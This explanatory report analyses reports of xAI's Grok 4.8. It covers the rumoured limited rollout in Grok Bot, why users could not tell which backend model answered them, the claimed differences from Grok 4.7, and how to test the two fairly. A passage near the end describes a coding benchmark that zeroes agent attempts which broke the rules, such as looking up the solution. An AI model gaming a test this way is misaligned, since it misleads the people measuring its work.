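| By 6 December | Teaser image with a "9" circulating on X; no general release | Reported by Schock, relaying TestingCatalog |

### The promised week

xAI's launch post for Grok Bot 1.0 carries the date 2 November, but that is almost certainly wrong. SpaceXSI (2026) lists no such post in a copy of its news index from 3 November, and 钛媒体 covered the launch on 12 November as that morning's news. So the new version came out one day after Musk's remarks, not eight days before them.

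SpaceXSI's launch post doesn't list a new model among the three main improvements in version 1.0, so it doesn't support the conclusion that Grok 4.8 arrived with that version. 钛媒体 points out that most of the main features had already appeared during the beta. Bots had been proposing tasks since 2 October, for example, and could make authorised purchases from 11 October. Version 1.0 added video meetings and support for Microsoft Teams, which xAI could have built on Grok 4.7.

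The speed and reliability gains xAI advertised could have come from a new backend model, from improved software around the old one, or from both. xAI gave no comparable figures for success rates, speed or resource use, so outsiders can't tell which, and neither could users whose Bot behaved differently that week. xAI may also have preferred to say nothing about a model that Musk had just called unimpressive.

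The release notes of 13 November don't show whether the soft rollout happened either, although that date falls inside the promised week. They are for developers who use xAI's models in their own programs, and their only entry about a Grok Bot release is for the August launch. They leave out even version 1.0, released two days earlier, so they would probably have left out a soft rollout inside Grok Bot too.

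The reports don't cover how many people received Grok 4.8, how xAI chose them or whether it told them. The pool of possible recipients was large. 钛媒体 confirms that the Premium, Super and Ultra subscriptions included Grok Bot. Its list omits the Plus tier, so Plus subscribers probably had no access. Companies could also buy seats for their staff, and colleagues could share a single Team Bot. If xAI switched a shared Bot to Grok 4.8, the whole team presumably used the new model, even if no one had agreed to test it.

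xAI does tell developers about some changes of this kind. On 2 September SpaceXSI gave two months' notice that a newer image model would start answering requests addressed to an older one. No report mentions a similar notice to Grok Bot users about Grok 4.8.

### The reports of several variants

Big Hat Group's newsletter of 29 November is the earliest dated report that xAI was testing multiple versions of Grok 4.8 through Grok Bot. The newsletter credits the claim to AI Shift News and The Grid Finance but doesn't explain where either outlet got the information. It adds no screenshot or tester's account of its own.

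It is also careless about dates. The same issue presents three older developments as November news, which SpaceXSI's release notes make easy to check:

- The price cut for agent tools, along with their support for Grok 4.1 Fast, dates from 19 November 2025, a year earlier.
- xAI's text-to-speech and speech-to-text services became generally available in March and April 2026.
- The transcription model that supposedly became the default in November had been the default since 17 September.

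The Grok 4.8 item can't be a year old, but it may be based entirely on Musk's earlier remarks. In early October he mentioned an especially fast variant of the model, and on 10 November he promised access for Bot users. A writer who combined these remarks and assumed that xAI had kept to its plan could report that several variants were in testing, even if nobody had seen one.

Schock repeated the claim on 6 December, qualifying it with "apparently", and added that it was unclear which variant xAI would release widely. He wrote that the coverage rested essentially on one source, TestingCatalog, and on Musk's posts. TestingCatalog may have had its own information, or it may have used the same material as the outlets that Big Hat Group credits. There are therefore at most two independent lines of evidence, and possibly none beyond Musk.

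The word "variant" is also vague. "Several variants" of Grok 4.8 could be one model running at different speeds or settings, since SpaceXSI describes Grok 4.7 Fast as the same model as Grok 4.7, and Grok 4.7 has four settings for how much it reasons before answering. They could also be successive checkpoints, which would fit Musk's statement that training was still under way, or models of different sizes.

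### What xAI had not published

A release to developers leaves a clear record. SpaceXSI's entries for Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all give release dates. The entry for Grok 4.7 also gives its identifier, "grok-4.7", and a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 500,000 tokens. It lists a price of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and both rates double for prompts above 200,000 tokens.

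The notes had none of this for Grok 4.8 on 13 November or, according to Schock's second-hand account, on 6 December. xAI charged the same basic rates for Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, even though the base model of Grok 4.7 was 40% larger than that of the other two. If it keeps to that practice, it may charge the same rates for Grok 4.8.

Without an identifier, outside testers can't be sure which model is answering when they send it a standard set of tasks. This helps explain why Schock found no benchmark results from independent testers. He also found none from xAI.

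Neither Big Hat Group nor Schock says whether Grok 4.8 has a model card or transparency report. Under SB 53, a transparency report may not have been due yet.

That release had no official date. Big Hat Group advised companies not to base purchasing or migration plans on the model, since reported testing shows only that development is continuing. The advice is sensible even if the newsletter was wrong about the variants.

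### The "9" in the teaser

The rumour of a 9 December release began with an image circulating on X that had a large, pale "9" in its upper right corner. The person who posted it took the number to be a date. TestingCatalog reported this reading, and Schock repeated it as an interpretation that xAI had not confirmed. He found no independent source for the date.

The single digit could refer to a month, but it could also refer to Grok 4.9, which Musk had been discussing since September. It could also be part of a countdown or just decoration. Schock doesn't report who made the image, and if it didn't come from xAI, the number is no evidence of the company's plans.

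A release on 9 December was plausible, since one was expected and the time Musk had estimated for the refinement had ended ten days earlier. But almost any date in December would have been plausible for the same reason, so this does little to support the reading. A 9 December release would also have come nearly two weeks before the earliest date suggested by the training of Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7.

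### Did xAI keep to Musk's dates?

Limited access was due to begin by 15 November. It likely began at some point that month, and perhaps somewhat more likely than not in the promised week, given Musk's record with short-notice announcements. No report mentions a postponement, and by the end of November several outlets were treating the tests as fact. But their reports don't give a start date, and would probably read much the same if access had begun on 25 November.

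The general release had not happened by 6 December, but Musk is not reported to have set a date for it. The time he estimated for the refinement had run out between 7 and 18 days earlier, and Schock reports no explanation from him for the overrun.

Musk did explain the delay to Grok 4.7 in September. According to IT之家, the likely cause was that reinforcement learning had penalised long answers too heavily, so the model stopped working on hard tasks too early and didn't check its work properly. Faults like this can appear late in training, when a release date is already public, and trying the model on real jobs is a good way to find them. A similar fault in Grok 4.8 would explain the overrun, but so would an initial estimate that was too optimistic.

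## Can a Grok Bot user tell that Grok 4.8 answered, and what did users report?

Most Grok Bot users had no reliable way to tell which model answered them in November 2026, and no user account in the published reports of the rollout clearly concerns Grok 4.8. A Bot that suddenly did better work might have been running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which xAI had started using in Grok Bot that autumn.

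### Which models were behind Grok Bot?

*Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post of 7 October in which Musk promised to use the backend model best suited to each job. Besides Opus 5.5, he named the image generator Midjourney, the music generator Suno and "other leading APIs". He didn't say which jobs would go to which model.

According to 凤凰网's *马斯克放大招* (2026), a very enthusiastic article from 9 October, a Grok Bot team member called Lauren had said earlier that the Bots themselves would run on Opus 5.5 and that xAI had begun switching them over in batches. A Bot could then start helper agents that used any model Cursor supports. This arrangement, with one main model directing the others, differs slightly from Musk's description of software that picks a model for each task. Both accounts can be true if Opus 5.5 was the usual choice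 and some tasks went to other models.

Reporters soon added details that Musk had left out. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), an audit by a machine-run news site, compared 13 headlines about the change with the underlying documents and rated seven as supported, five as stretched and one as unsupported. Android Headlines, for example, had reported that Claude handles "heavy reasoning and coding", a detail found in none of the documents. 凤凰网 made a similar claim. This division of labour is plausible, but too uncertain for a user to conclude that Claude did a hard coding job, let alone that Grok 4.8 did an easy one.

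The arrangement was probably still in place in November. In an undated help page, SpaceXSI treats sending a task to Opus 5.5 as normal practice. The page can't be older than September, when Anthropic released that model. SpaceXSI's *Teams and enterprises* says that Grok Bot uses the company's own models and may also use other companies' models. That page uses the name SpaceXSI, which Musk only agreed to on 4 October. Neither page proves which models Grok Bot was using on a given day in mid-November, and SpaceXSI warns that the set of models changes over time.

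xAI did have a financial reason to cut back on Claude. 凤凰网 gives the price of Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, against $2 and $6 for Grok 4.7. Users pay the same per token whichever model does the work, so xAI presumably bears the extra cost. The article cites industry insiders who expected the list of models to shrink once large numbers of users arrived. On the other hand, Musk still ranked Opus 5.5 above Grok 4.8 on 10 November, which was a good reason to keep it for difficult jobs.

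The switch to Opus 5.5 in batches makes users' later impressions harder to interpret. The reports don't give an end date. If the switch continued into November, it overlapped with the Grok 4.8 rollout, and a user whose Bot improved that month could have been moved to either model.

### The fast version of Grok 4.8

It is unclear from Schock's wording whether the very fast variant of Grok 4.8 that Musk mentioned in early October was already answering simple requests or was only planned. Musk may have made the remark in the same discussion as the routing post, because The Stochastic Parrot describes a follow-up in which he distinguished simple questions from complex ones. Its summary doesn't mention Grok 4.8, so these could be two separate posts. If they belong together, the fast variant was only planned, because Musk was explaining what SpaceX would do "going forward".

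A plan also better fits the limited access Musk promised in November. xAI may have been testing the variant on a small amount of traffic by then, but there is no evidence of that.

It is unclear what kind of model Musk meant. SpaceXSI charges twice the standard price per token for Grok 4.7 Fast and offers it only inside Cursor and Grok Build. If the new variant was also the full model run faster, xAI would be using its more expensive service for its easiest requests, which seems odd unless speed was the only goal. A smaller model, or Grok 4.8 with less reasoning before each answer, would suit simple requests better.

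If xAI did carry out the plan in November, many users may have received Grok 4.8 without being able to tell, because almost any current model can find the time of a meeting or file a receipt. Good models differ mainly on long or difficult jobs, which under this plan would have gone to another model.

### What users could see and choose

Grok Bot doesn't show which model answered a request, according to SpaceXSI, and a user's usage and spending pages record only that the work was done in Grok Bot. Users can't identify the model from the bill either, because the price per token is the same for every model. A user might notice the monthly allowance running out faster or slower, but that also depends on the kind of work and the effort each task takes.

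Cursor's *Security FAQ* says that Grok Bot selects the model itself and gives customers no model picker. Companies that use Cursor can normally restrict their staff to a list of approved models, but this list doesn't apply to Grok Bot, so a company had no setting to keep an unfinished model out of its accounts. Cursor tells customers whose contracts restrict outside data processors to contact their account team. That could keep a company's data away from Anthropic, but probably not from Grok 4.8, because the restriction applies to companies rather than to individual models, and xAI makes both Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.8.

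Inspecting the app's network traffic is unlikely to reveal which model answered. SpaceXSI's *Teams and enterprises* says the apps send each request to Cursor's servers, which forward prompts to a model provider. The user's device would presumably show a connection to Cursor whichever model was used.

xAI's documents may contradict each other on one point. The Stochastic Parrot found that Cursor's help page said Grok Bot doesn't show the underlying model, while xAI's security page said that usage analytics show the model that served each request. One page may have been out of date, or the security page may have meant a report that only a company's administrators can open. If such a report exists and names individual models, an administrator could have checked whether colleagues were getting Grok 4.8. No published report mentions anyone doing so.

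The exception is coding. In August, HarryMunro asked on Cursor's forum about the coding agents that Grok Bot starts (*Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*). According to the reply, these agents run in the user's own Cursor account, where the user can see and manage them. They use the default model in the user's settings unless the user tells the Bot to use another. A user who picks Grok 4.7 for these agents knows which model wrote the code, but still doesn't know which model processed the request, started the agent and reported the result.

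### Asking the Bot, or testing what it knows

Asking the Bot which model it is provides weak evidence, because a language model's answer comes from its training data and any instructions the company has placed before the conversation. xAI can have every backend model introduce itself as Grok Bot, and an early checkpoint of Grok 4.8 might well call itself Grok 4.7.

凤凰网 describes a cleverer attempt, the "Tibo test". The testers asked their Bot who Tibo was, without letting it search the web. It answered correctly, and they concluded that they had reached the newest model, because a model can't recognise someone who became known only after its training data ends. The test can rule out an old model, but any recent model whose training data covers Tibo will pass, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them gave it. The article doesn't mention a comparison with Grok 4.7, which was less than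 three weeks old at the time.

A careful user could run a better test for Grok 4.8. Developers can call Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 by name, so the user could ask both the same twenty questions about recent events, with web search off, and then ask the Bot. If the Bot consistently answered questions correctly that both of the others got wrong, it would probably be running on a third model. The user would first have to check that the Bot's memory didn't contain answers from earlier web research. Even then, the third model could be one of Musk's "other leading APIs", because Grok 4.8 wasn't available under its own name for comparison.

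### Why an impression is weak evidence

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that xAI gives Grok 4.8 to 5% of Grok Bot users without telling them. Of the users who have it, 90% feel that their Bot has changed. Of those who don't, 20% feel the same, perhaps because they have read Musk's post or because their Bot happened to work well that week.

Out of 1,000 users, 50 have Grok 4.8, and 45 of them notice a change. Of the other 950, 190 also notice a change. So only 45 of the 235 users who notice a change, or about 19%, have Grok 4.8. Noticing a change raises the probability that a user has the new model from 5% to 19%, but about four in five users who post "I've got Grok 4.8" on that basis will be wrong.

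The result depends heavily on the share of users who have the model, which xAI hasn't published. It also depends on how many people would notice a change even without the model, and a big product update could easily raise that number. The table holds the 90% figure fixed and varies the other two.

| Users with Grok 4.8 | Chance of having it if 20% of the others notice a change | Chance if 50% of the others do |
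| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 2% |
| 5% | 19% | 9% |
| 20% | 53% | 31% |
| 50% | 82% | 64% |

Routing lowers these figures further for any single answer. If only half of a test user's tasks go to Grok 4.8, the chance that it wrote a particular reply in the original example is about 10%.

Collecting more impressions doesn't solve the problem. Of the 1,000 users, 200 would report a change even without the rollout, and 235 would report one with it. An observer who saw many excited posts in mid-November couldn't tell whether the rollout had happened, because one popular post about Grok 4.8 could easily persuade another 35 people that their Bot felt different.

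### What users reported

No first-hand account in the published reports can be linked to Grok 4.8. Big Hat Group repeated the claim that several variants were in testing, but doesn't describe any task that one of them performed. People may have described the model on X or in forums without press coverage, but they would also have had difficulty showing which model they had used.

The basic details of a user report are all missing: the job, what the model did, why the user thought it was Grok 4.8, and how another model handled the same job. Musk is the only named person on record with a view of the model's quality, and he said it did not impress him yet.

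Several enthusiastic accounts of Grok Bot predate the rollout, so they aren't evidence about Grok 4.8. In one, from 凤凰网, xAI's head of product, Akshaya, mentioned a feature to a Bot during a customer call. The Bot wrote a full product specification within seconds, a coding agent started work, and the code was eventually ready to merge. Akshaya, who was well placed to know, said staff had been using Anthropic's Opus 5.5 internally, so the story is about that model. Akshaya also had an interest in promoting Grok Bot.

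The same article describes a user's Bot called Pulse, which checks the user's mentions on X every hour and passes on the ones that need a reply. Opus 5.5 supposedly takes over the reasoning when necessary and makes the work much faster. Grok Bot doesn't show which model it is using, so it isn't clear how the user knew this. The user may have inferred it from Musk's announcement and because the Bot seemed faster. A report about Grok 4.8 based on the same reasoning would be no better evidence of which model answered.

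### Product updates in the same weeks

Grok Bot itself changed during November, which would have complicated even a careful before-and-after comparison. xAI's launch post for version 1.0 is dated 2 November, although 钛媒体 reported the launch on 12 November as that morning's news. By the end of the month, Grok Bot had reached version 1.3.0. According to Big Hat Group, that update let a Bot in the workplace chat program Slack hand a job to another Bot and return the result in the original conversation. A user could then see a better answer in the same thread because a different Bot, with its own instructions and memory, had done the work.

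Memory is probably the easiest of these causes to overlook. SpaceXSI says in the launch post for version 1.0 that Bots learn from everyone they work with and keep improving their understanding of a team's preferences. If they do, a Bot should seem better in its fourth week than in its first, even if the model stays the same.

| What a user might notice | Possible cause other than Grok 4.8 |
| --- | --- |
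| Browser jobs finish sooner and fail less often | Improvements advertised with version 1.0 |
| Documents and presentations look better | Improvements advertised with version 1.0, or Opus 5.5 |
| The allowance lasts longer | Version 1.0 uses fewer resources per task |
| The Bot offers to do unfinished work | A feature xAI had been adding since early October |
| The Bot knows how the team likes things done | Memory built up over several weeks |
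| A Slack request gets a more expert answer | A handoff to another Bot, new in version 1.3.0 |
| Hard problems go better | xAI switched the Bot to Opus 5.5 |

Complaints are just as hard to attribute. If a Bot became slower or started making mistakes, the cause could be an unfinished checkpoint of Grok 4.8, a fault in a new feature, or a router that had begun sending the job to a cheaper model. xAI had also rewritten its inference software. If it moved older models onto that software too, their speed and reliability could have changed without any change to the models.

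Better evidence would come from a user whom xAI had told about the switch, or from a screen or log showing the model's name. That name would most likely appear in Cursor, where users choose models for their coding agents. xAI offered Grok 4.7 Fast there without putting it on the public API. If Cursor also offered Grok 4.8, a programmer could give it and Grok 4.7 the same repair in two copies of a project and know which model produced each result.

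## Was Grok 4.8 nothing like Grok 4.7?

Musk's claim that Grok 4.8 was very different from Grok 4.7 can mean that xAI built it differently, that it behaves differently or that it performs better. None of these follows from the others. A company can rewrite its software and get much the same answers, or train a model to write twice as much without making it more useful. Nearly everything Musk said on 10 November was about how xAI built the model, and in that sense the claim is partly true. There is no direct evidence that the model behaves differently, and the only evidence about its performance is Musk's opinion, which was lukewarm.

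### Grok 4.7 as the baseline

xAI published a set of test results in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). The table gives them with the better of the two rival scores that xAI chose to include. All are percentages except for AA Briefcase, which is an Elo rating.

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | Better rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CursorBench 4.0 (long coding tasks) | 40.4 | 46.3 | Fable 5.1, 51.8 |
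| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 65.2 | 71.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 72.7 |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 53.0 | 64.0 | Fable 5.1, 56.4 |
| AA Briefcase v1.1 (multi-hour office work) | 1,546 | 1,657 | Fable 5.1, 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (multi-hour terminal work) | 20.3 | 38.0 | Fable 5.1, 57.9 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 15.8 | 19.6 | Fable 5.1, 6.7 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 48.5 | 56.7 | Fable 5.1, 62.1 |

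Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 on all seven benchmarks and nearly doubled its score on long terminal jobs. On six of them, xAI ran Grok 4.7 at its top reasoning setting, "xhigh", and Grok 4.6 one step lower, at "high", so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning. On DeepSWE, both ran at "high", and Grok 4.7 scored 5.8 percentage points higher.

That reasoning costs money. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) cites measurements by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that runs every model through the same tests. Grok 4.7 at its top setting cost about $3.74 per task, compared with $1.86 for Grok 4.6 at "high". With both at "high", Grok 4.7 still cost 47% more (roughly $2.73 per task), although xAI charged the same price per token for both.

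The newer model also wrote far more. Cross (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, cites Artificial Analysis's counts of about 81,000 output tokens per task for Grok 4.7 at "xhigh", 36,000 for Grok 4.6 at "high", and 27,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum. Digital Matters attributes the higher cost to the longer output, but at $6 per million tokens, 81,000 tokens account for only 49 cents of the $3.74. Most of the rest is presumably input, because an agent sends the history of its work back to the model at every step, and that history grows as the work continues. Artificial Analysis's *Grok 4.6* reports a later run in which that model took in about 57 times as many tokens as it wrote.

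Cross reports that Grok 4.7 answered 47% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, and Grok 4.6 answered 48%. The "hallucination rate" fell from 34% for Grok 4.6 to 29% for Grok 4.7. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate only over the questions a model didn't answer correctly, as the share it answered wrongly instead of saying it didn't know. Cross mistakenly reads the 29% as the model making things up nearly one time in three. Grok 4.7 gave wrong answers to about 15% of all the questions, and Grok 4.6 to about 18%. Grok 4.7 seems to have had no more factual knowledge than Grok 4.6, but it said a bit more often that it didn't know.

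### What 400 billion more parameters buy

At 2.5 trillion parameters, Grok 4.8 would be about 19% larger than Grok 4.7, which has 2.1 trillion according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. Both figures come from Musk. In its launch post for Grok 4.7, xAI mentions only a "new, larger base model".

Judged by size, Grok 4.7 was the major departure. It was 40% larger than Grok 4.6, a bigger increase than the one from Grok 4.7 to Grok 4.8.

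A model's total size is a poor guide to its ability. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which part of the model is divided into many parallel blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. A model with 2.5 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion for each token does less arithmetic per token than one with 2.1 trillion that uses 200 billion. The reports don't include the number of parameters used per token for either Grok model, or the amount of text xAI trained them on, which matters about as much as size.

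Even with everything else equal, a 19% increase in size is a small step. In a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, one part of a model's prediction error is inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power 0.34. Making the model 19% larger cuts that part by about 6%, and at this scale it is already a small part of the total error. The 6% is only a rough estimate, because the researchers fitted the formula to much smaller models that use all their parameters for every token.

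xAI's own models point the same way. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 were the same size, but Grok 4.6 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, against 56 for Grok 4.5, as SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) shows. Then the model grew by 40%, and its factual recall stayed where it was. Recall is the ability I would most expect extra parameters to help with, so that second result is surprising. It might partly reflect the choice of training text.

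### Replacing JAX and SGLang

The only real difference from earlier Grok models is the software used to train and run Grok 4.8. According to EconoTimes, Musk said that xAI had replaced JAX and SGLang with C and C++ systems for reinforcement learning and inference. He had also mentioned C++ training software in September, which would mean xAI changed its software at every stage.

JAX is a Google library for training neural networks. An engineer writes the model's mathematics in Python, and JAX computes the gradients, which measure how much the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. A compiler then turns the calculation into instructions for the chips. SGLang is an open-source program for inference. It groups requests from many users so that the chips can process them together. It also keeps intermediate results for text the model has already processed, which saves a lot of repeated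 work when an agent resends a long history.

C and C++ are older languages that give programmers closer control over memory and timing. Without JAX, xAI's engineers would have to supply the gradient calculations themselves. They would also have to split the model across many chips, since 2.5 trillion parameters fill 2.5 terabytes even at one byte each, and keep training running when some of those chips fail. Without SGLang, they would need their own way to group requests and store intermediate results. They would also have to check that the new programs calculate the same thing as the old ones, which is slow and could plausibly explain a delay of weeks.

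If the engineers succeed, the answers hardly change, because two correct programs running the same parameters should give nearly the same probabilities for each next token. The benefits are mostly in speed, cost and reliability. They may be smaller than readers might expect from a switch away from Python, because JAX already ran the heavy arithmetic outside Python.

Faster software can still lead to a better model indirectly. If xAI can generate attempts 30% faster, it can fit 30% more of them into the same weeks of reinforcement learning. But the improvement then comes from the extra training, which xAI could also have done with the old software by spending more.

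### When two programs disagree about one model

Software can affect what a model learns through small differences in rounding. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the attempts and another calculates how to adjust the parameters. That calculation assumes that the attempts came from exactly the model being adjusted. Both programs load the same parameters, but computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. As a result, the two programs may assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

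Tiny gaps in log probability can add up over a long answer, because the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the program that generated the answer gives every token a log probability 0.001 higher than the other program does, which is the difference between a probability of 50.05% and one of 50%. Over an answer of *n* tokens, the two programs' probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of e^(0.001*n*), which is about 7.4 for 2,000 tokens.

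Real gaps vary from token to token and partly cancel. If they are independent and have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.001, the typical total grows only with the square root of *n*. The last row of the table uses Grok 4.7's average output length per task.

| Tokens | Factor if the gap is always 0.001 | Typical factor if the gaps are random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 2,000 | 7.4 | 1.05 |
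| 10,000 | About 22,000 | 1.11 |
| 81,000 | About 10^35 | 1.33 |

A consistent error is therefore far more dangerous than random rounding, especially for an agent that writes a lot. Engineers can correct for the gap by weighting each attempt by the ratio of the two probabilities. When some ratios get very large, a few attempts dominate the training, so engineers usually cap the ratios, which brings back some of the error.

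In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with its randomness turned off and got 80 different answers, because the server's arithmetic depended on how many requests it was handling together. In a small reinforcement learning experiment, the model's scores collapsed partway through when they ignored the mismatch between the two programs. Training went smoothly when they either corrected for the mismatch or made the programs' results identical. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi and colleagues (2025) traced much of the problem to a popular number format that keeps few digits, and found that a format with more digits made training more stable.

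Writing both programs itself could let xAI make them do arithmetic the same way, which would be a good reason for the rewrite. The rewrite could equally have introduced new discrepancies, as new software often does. No report connects either possibility with Grok 4.8.

### Fine-tuning data and the scoring of attempts

The revised fine-tuning data probably did more to change how Grok 4.8 behaves. A model imitates its examples, so if the new ones show an agent checking a spreadsheet before sending it, the model will tend to do that too. But xAI had done something similar for Grok 4.6, when it used Grok 4.5 to regenerate the examples across several subjects and levels of reasoning, then had models filter out the bad ones. SpaceXAI credits the result with "improved behavior". Musk's "extensive revisions" for Grok 4.8 could be a bigger or smaller change than that.

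Reinforcement learning can change behaviour just as directly. Before its delayed release, Grok 4.7 stopped too early on hard tasks, probably because of the heavy penalty on long answers that IT之家 reported.

A made-up example shows how that happens. Suppose a model earns one point for solving a hard task. Working through the task takes 60,000 tokens and succeeds 30% of the time, while a quick guess takes 5,000 tokens and succeeds 5% of the time. If training deducts 0.002 points per 1,000 tokens, the long attempt earns 0.18 points on average and the guess earns 0.04, so the model learns to persist. If the deduction is 0.005, the long attempt earns nothing on average and the guess earns 0.025, so the model learns to guess. The larger deduction also discourages checking. A check that takes 4,000 tokens and adds one percentage point to the chance of success raises the average score under the first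 deduction but lowers it under the second.

In this example, the model's starting parameters, software and tasks stay the same, and whether it gives up depends on one number in the scoring.

The finished Grok 4.7 behaved in the opposite way. SpaceXAI advertised that it "works longer on difficult tasks" and checks its work more carefully, and Artificial Analysis found that it cost more per task. Before the delay, Musk had said Grok 4.7 would use tokens more efficiently than Grok 4.6, according to The Standard. The simplest explanation is that xAI loosened the penalty and accepted the higher cost, though neither xAI nor Musk is reported to have said so.

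Grok 4.8 had new fine-tuning data and its own run of reinforcement learning, so it very likely behaves at least somewhat differently from Grok 4.7. But no published evidence, such as transcripts, token counts or rates of abandoned tasks, shows that users would find it a different sort of assistant. Some users might also notice a loss, because xAI trained Grok 4.7 to "natively understand" the software around Grok Bot, and the reports don't say whether xAI did the same for Grok 4.8.

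Of the changes in how xAI built the model, only the software can fairly be called a "major departure". xAI had been enlarging the base model, revising examples and adding more reinforcement learning all year.

### How good did Musk think it was?

Musk lowered his forecasts for Grok 4.7 as its release approached. In August he said it would surpass all existing models, though Anthropic might soon release better ones, The Standard reports. On 14 September, a week before the launch, he rated it about level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 and below Opus 5.1, and said its multimodal performance (its handling of images and other non-text material) still needed fixing, according to IT之家. The August forecast was too high, since xAI's own table shows that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already out in August, beat Grok 4.7 on software engineering and clinical reasoning.

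Grok 4.8 did not yet impress Musk in November. He expected it to be clearly better than Grok 4.7 but, in Schock's account, called it "Not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. If Grok 4.7 was about as good as Opus 5.0, then Musk placed Grok 4.8 somewhere between the two Anthropic models. That is a wide range, and it doesn't suggest that Grok 4.8 was far ahead of other models.

The rising evaluation scores are little help in comparing Grok 4.8 with Grok 4.7, because the comparison is only with Grok 4.8's own earlier checkpoints. Scores can rise for weeks and still be below those of the finished Grok 4.7. So the version that Grok Bot users were due to receive in November may have been worse than the model it replaced, at least on some tasks.

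The final model will probably be better than Grok 4.7. Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 both improved on their predecessors in most published tests, and xAI can hold a disappointing model back until it improves. But nobody outside xAI can say how much better the final model will be, because there is no score for any version of Grok 4.8.

### A fair test

Big Hat Group suggests that companies prepare their test tasks and pass marks before the release. This is good advice, partly because it stops people from choosing tasks afterwards to suit the result they want.

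Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* is a reasonable template for comparing coding ability. The firm gives each agent the same 322 tasks from three benchmarks and averages three attempts at each. An attempt that would have passed gets a zero if the agent broke the rules, such as by looking up the solution. The firm also compares harnesses separately. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, and a good one can make a weak model look strong.

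To compare Grok 4.8 with Grok 4.7, testers would need to run both in the same harness, with the same tools, time limit and reasoning setting. Ideally they would run both models in two harnesses, Grok Bot's and a neutral one, because Grok 4.7 was specially trained for Grok Bot. If xAI is still changing Grok 4.8, the testers would also need a fixed identifier or at least the date of the checkpoint. To test office work, they could give both models identical copies of an invented company's mailbox and files.

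Using the same tasks for both models makes a small test much more informative. Suppose both models try the same 300 tasks once and get the same result on 260. Grok 4.8 solves 28 of the other 40, and Grok 4.7 solves the remaining 12. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. If each model had tried a different set of 300 tasks, the same overall difference of about five percentage points could easily be luck.

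Programs can grade most code. Graders should review reports, emails and presentations in random order, with the model's name hidden. Testers should also record cost, time and the number of steps, since a model that solves 5% more tasks at twice the price is not better for everyone.

They would also have to run both models on the same version of each test. Artificial Analysis lists Grok 4.6 at 31 on version 5.0.2 of its Intelligence Index, but xAI reported 61 for it in August, before Artificial Analysis changed the tests. If a new score for Grok 4.8 were compared with Grok 4.7's launch score, Grok 4.8 could look worse only because the index had become harder.

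Scores can't show whether Grok 4.8 is "nothing like" Grok 4.7, because two models can get equal scores in very different ways. One way to test the claim is to show judges pairs of unlabelled work logs and ask whether the same model produced both. Judges who can't tell the models apart will be right about half the time. If judges can tell Grok 4.8 from Grok 4.7 no more easily than they can tell Grok 4.7 from Grok 4.6, then Grok 4.8 is an ordinary new version. The testers should also count specific habits, such as how often each model gives up, checks its work, admits that it doesn't know something or asks before sending an email, because the judges may only be noticing a superficial change, such as a new greeting.

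Outsiders can't easily test the new software. If Grok 4.8 is faster, the cause could be the C++ programs, fewer active parameters or more chips. xAI could isolate the software's effect by running Grok 4.7 on it and publishing the difference in speed.
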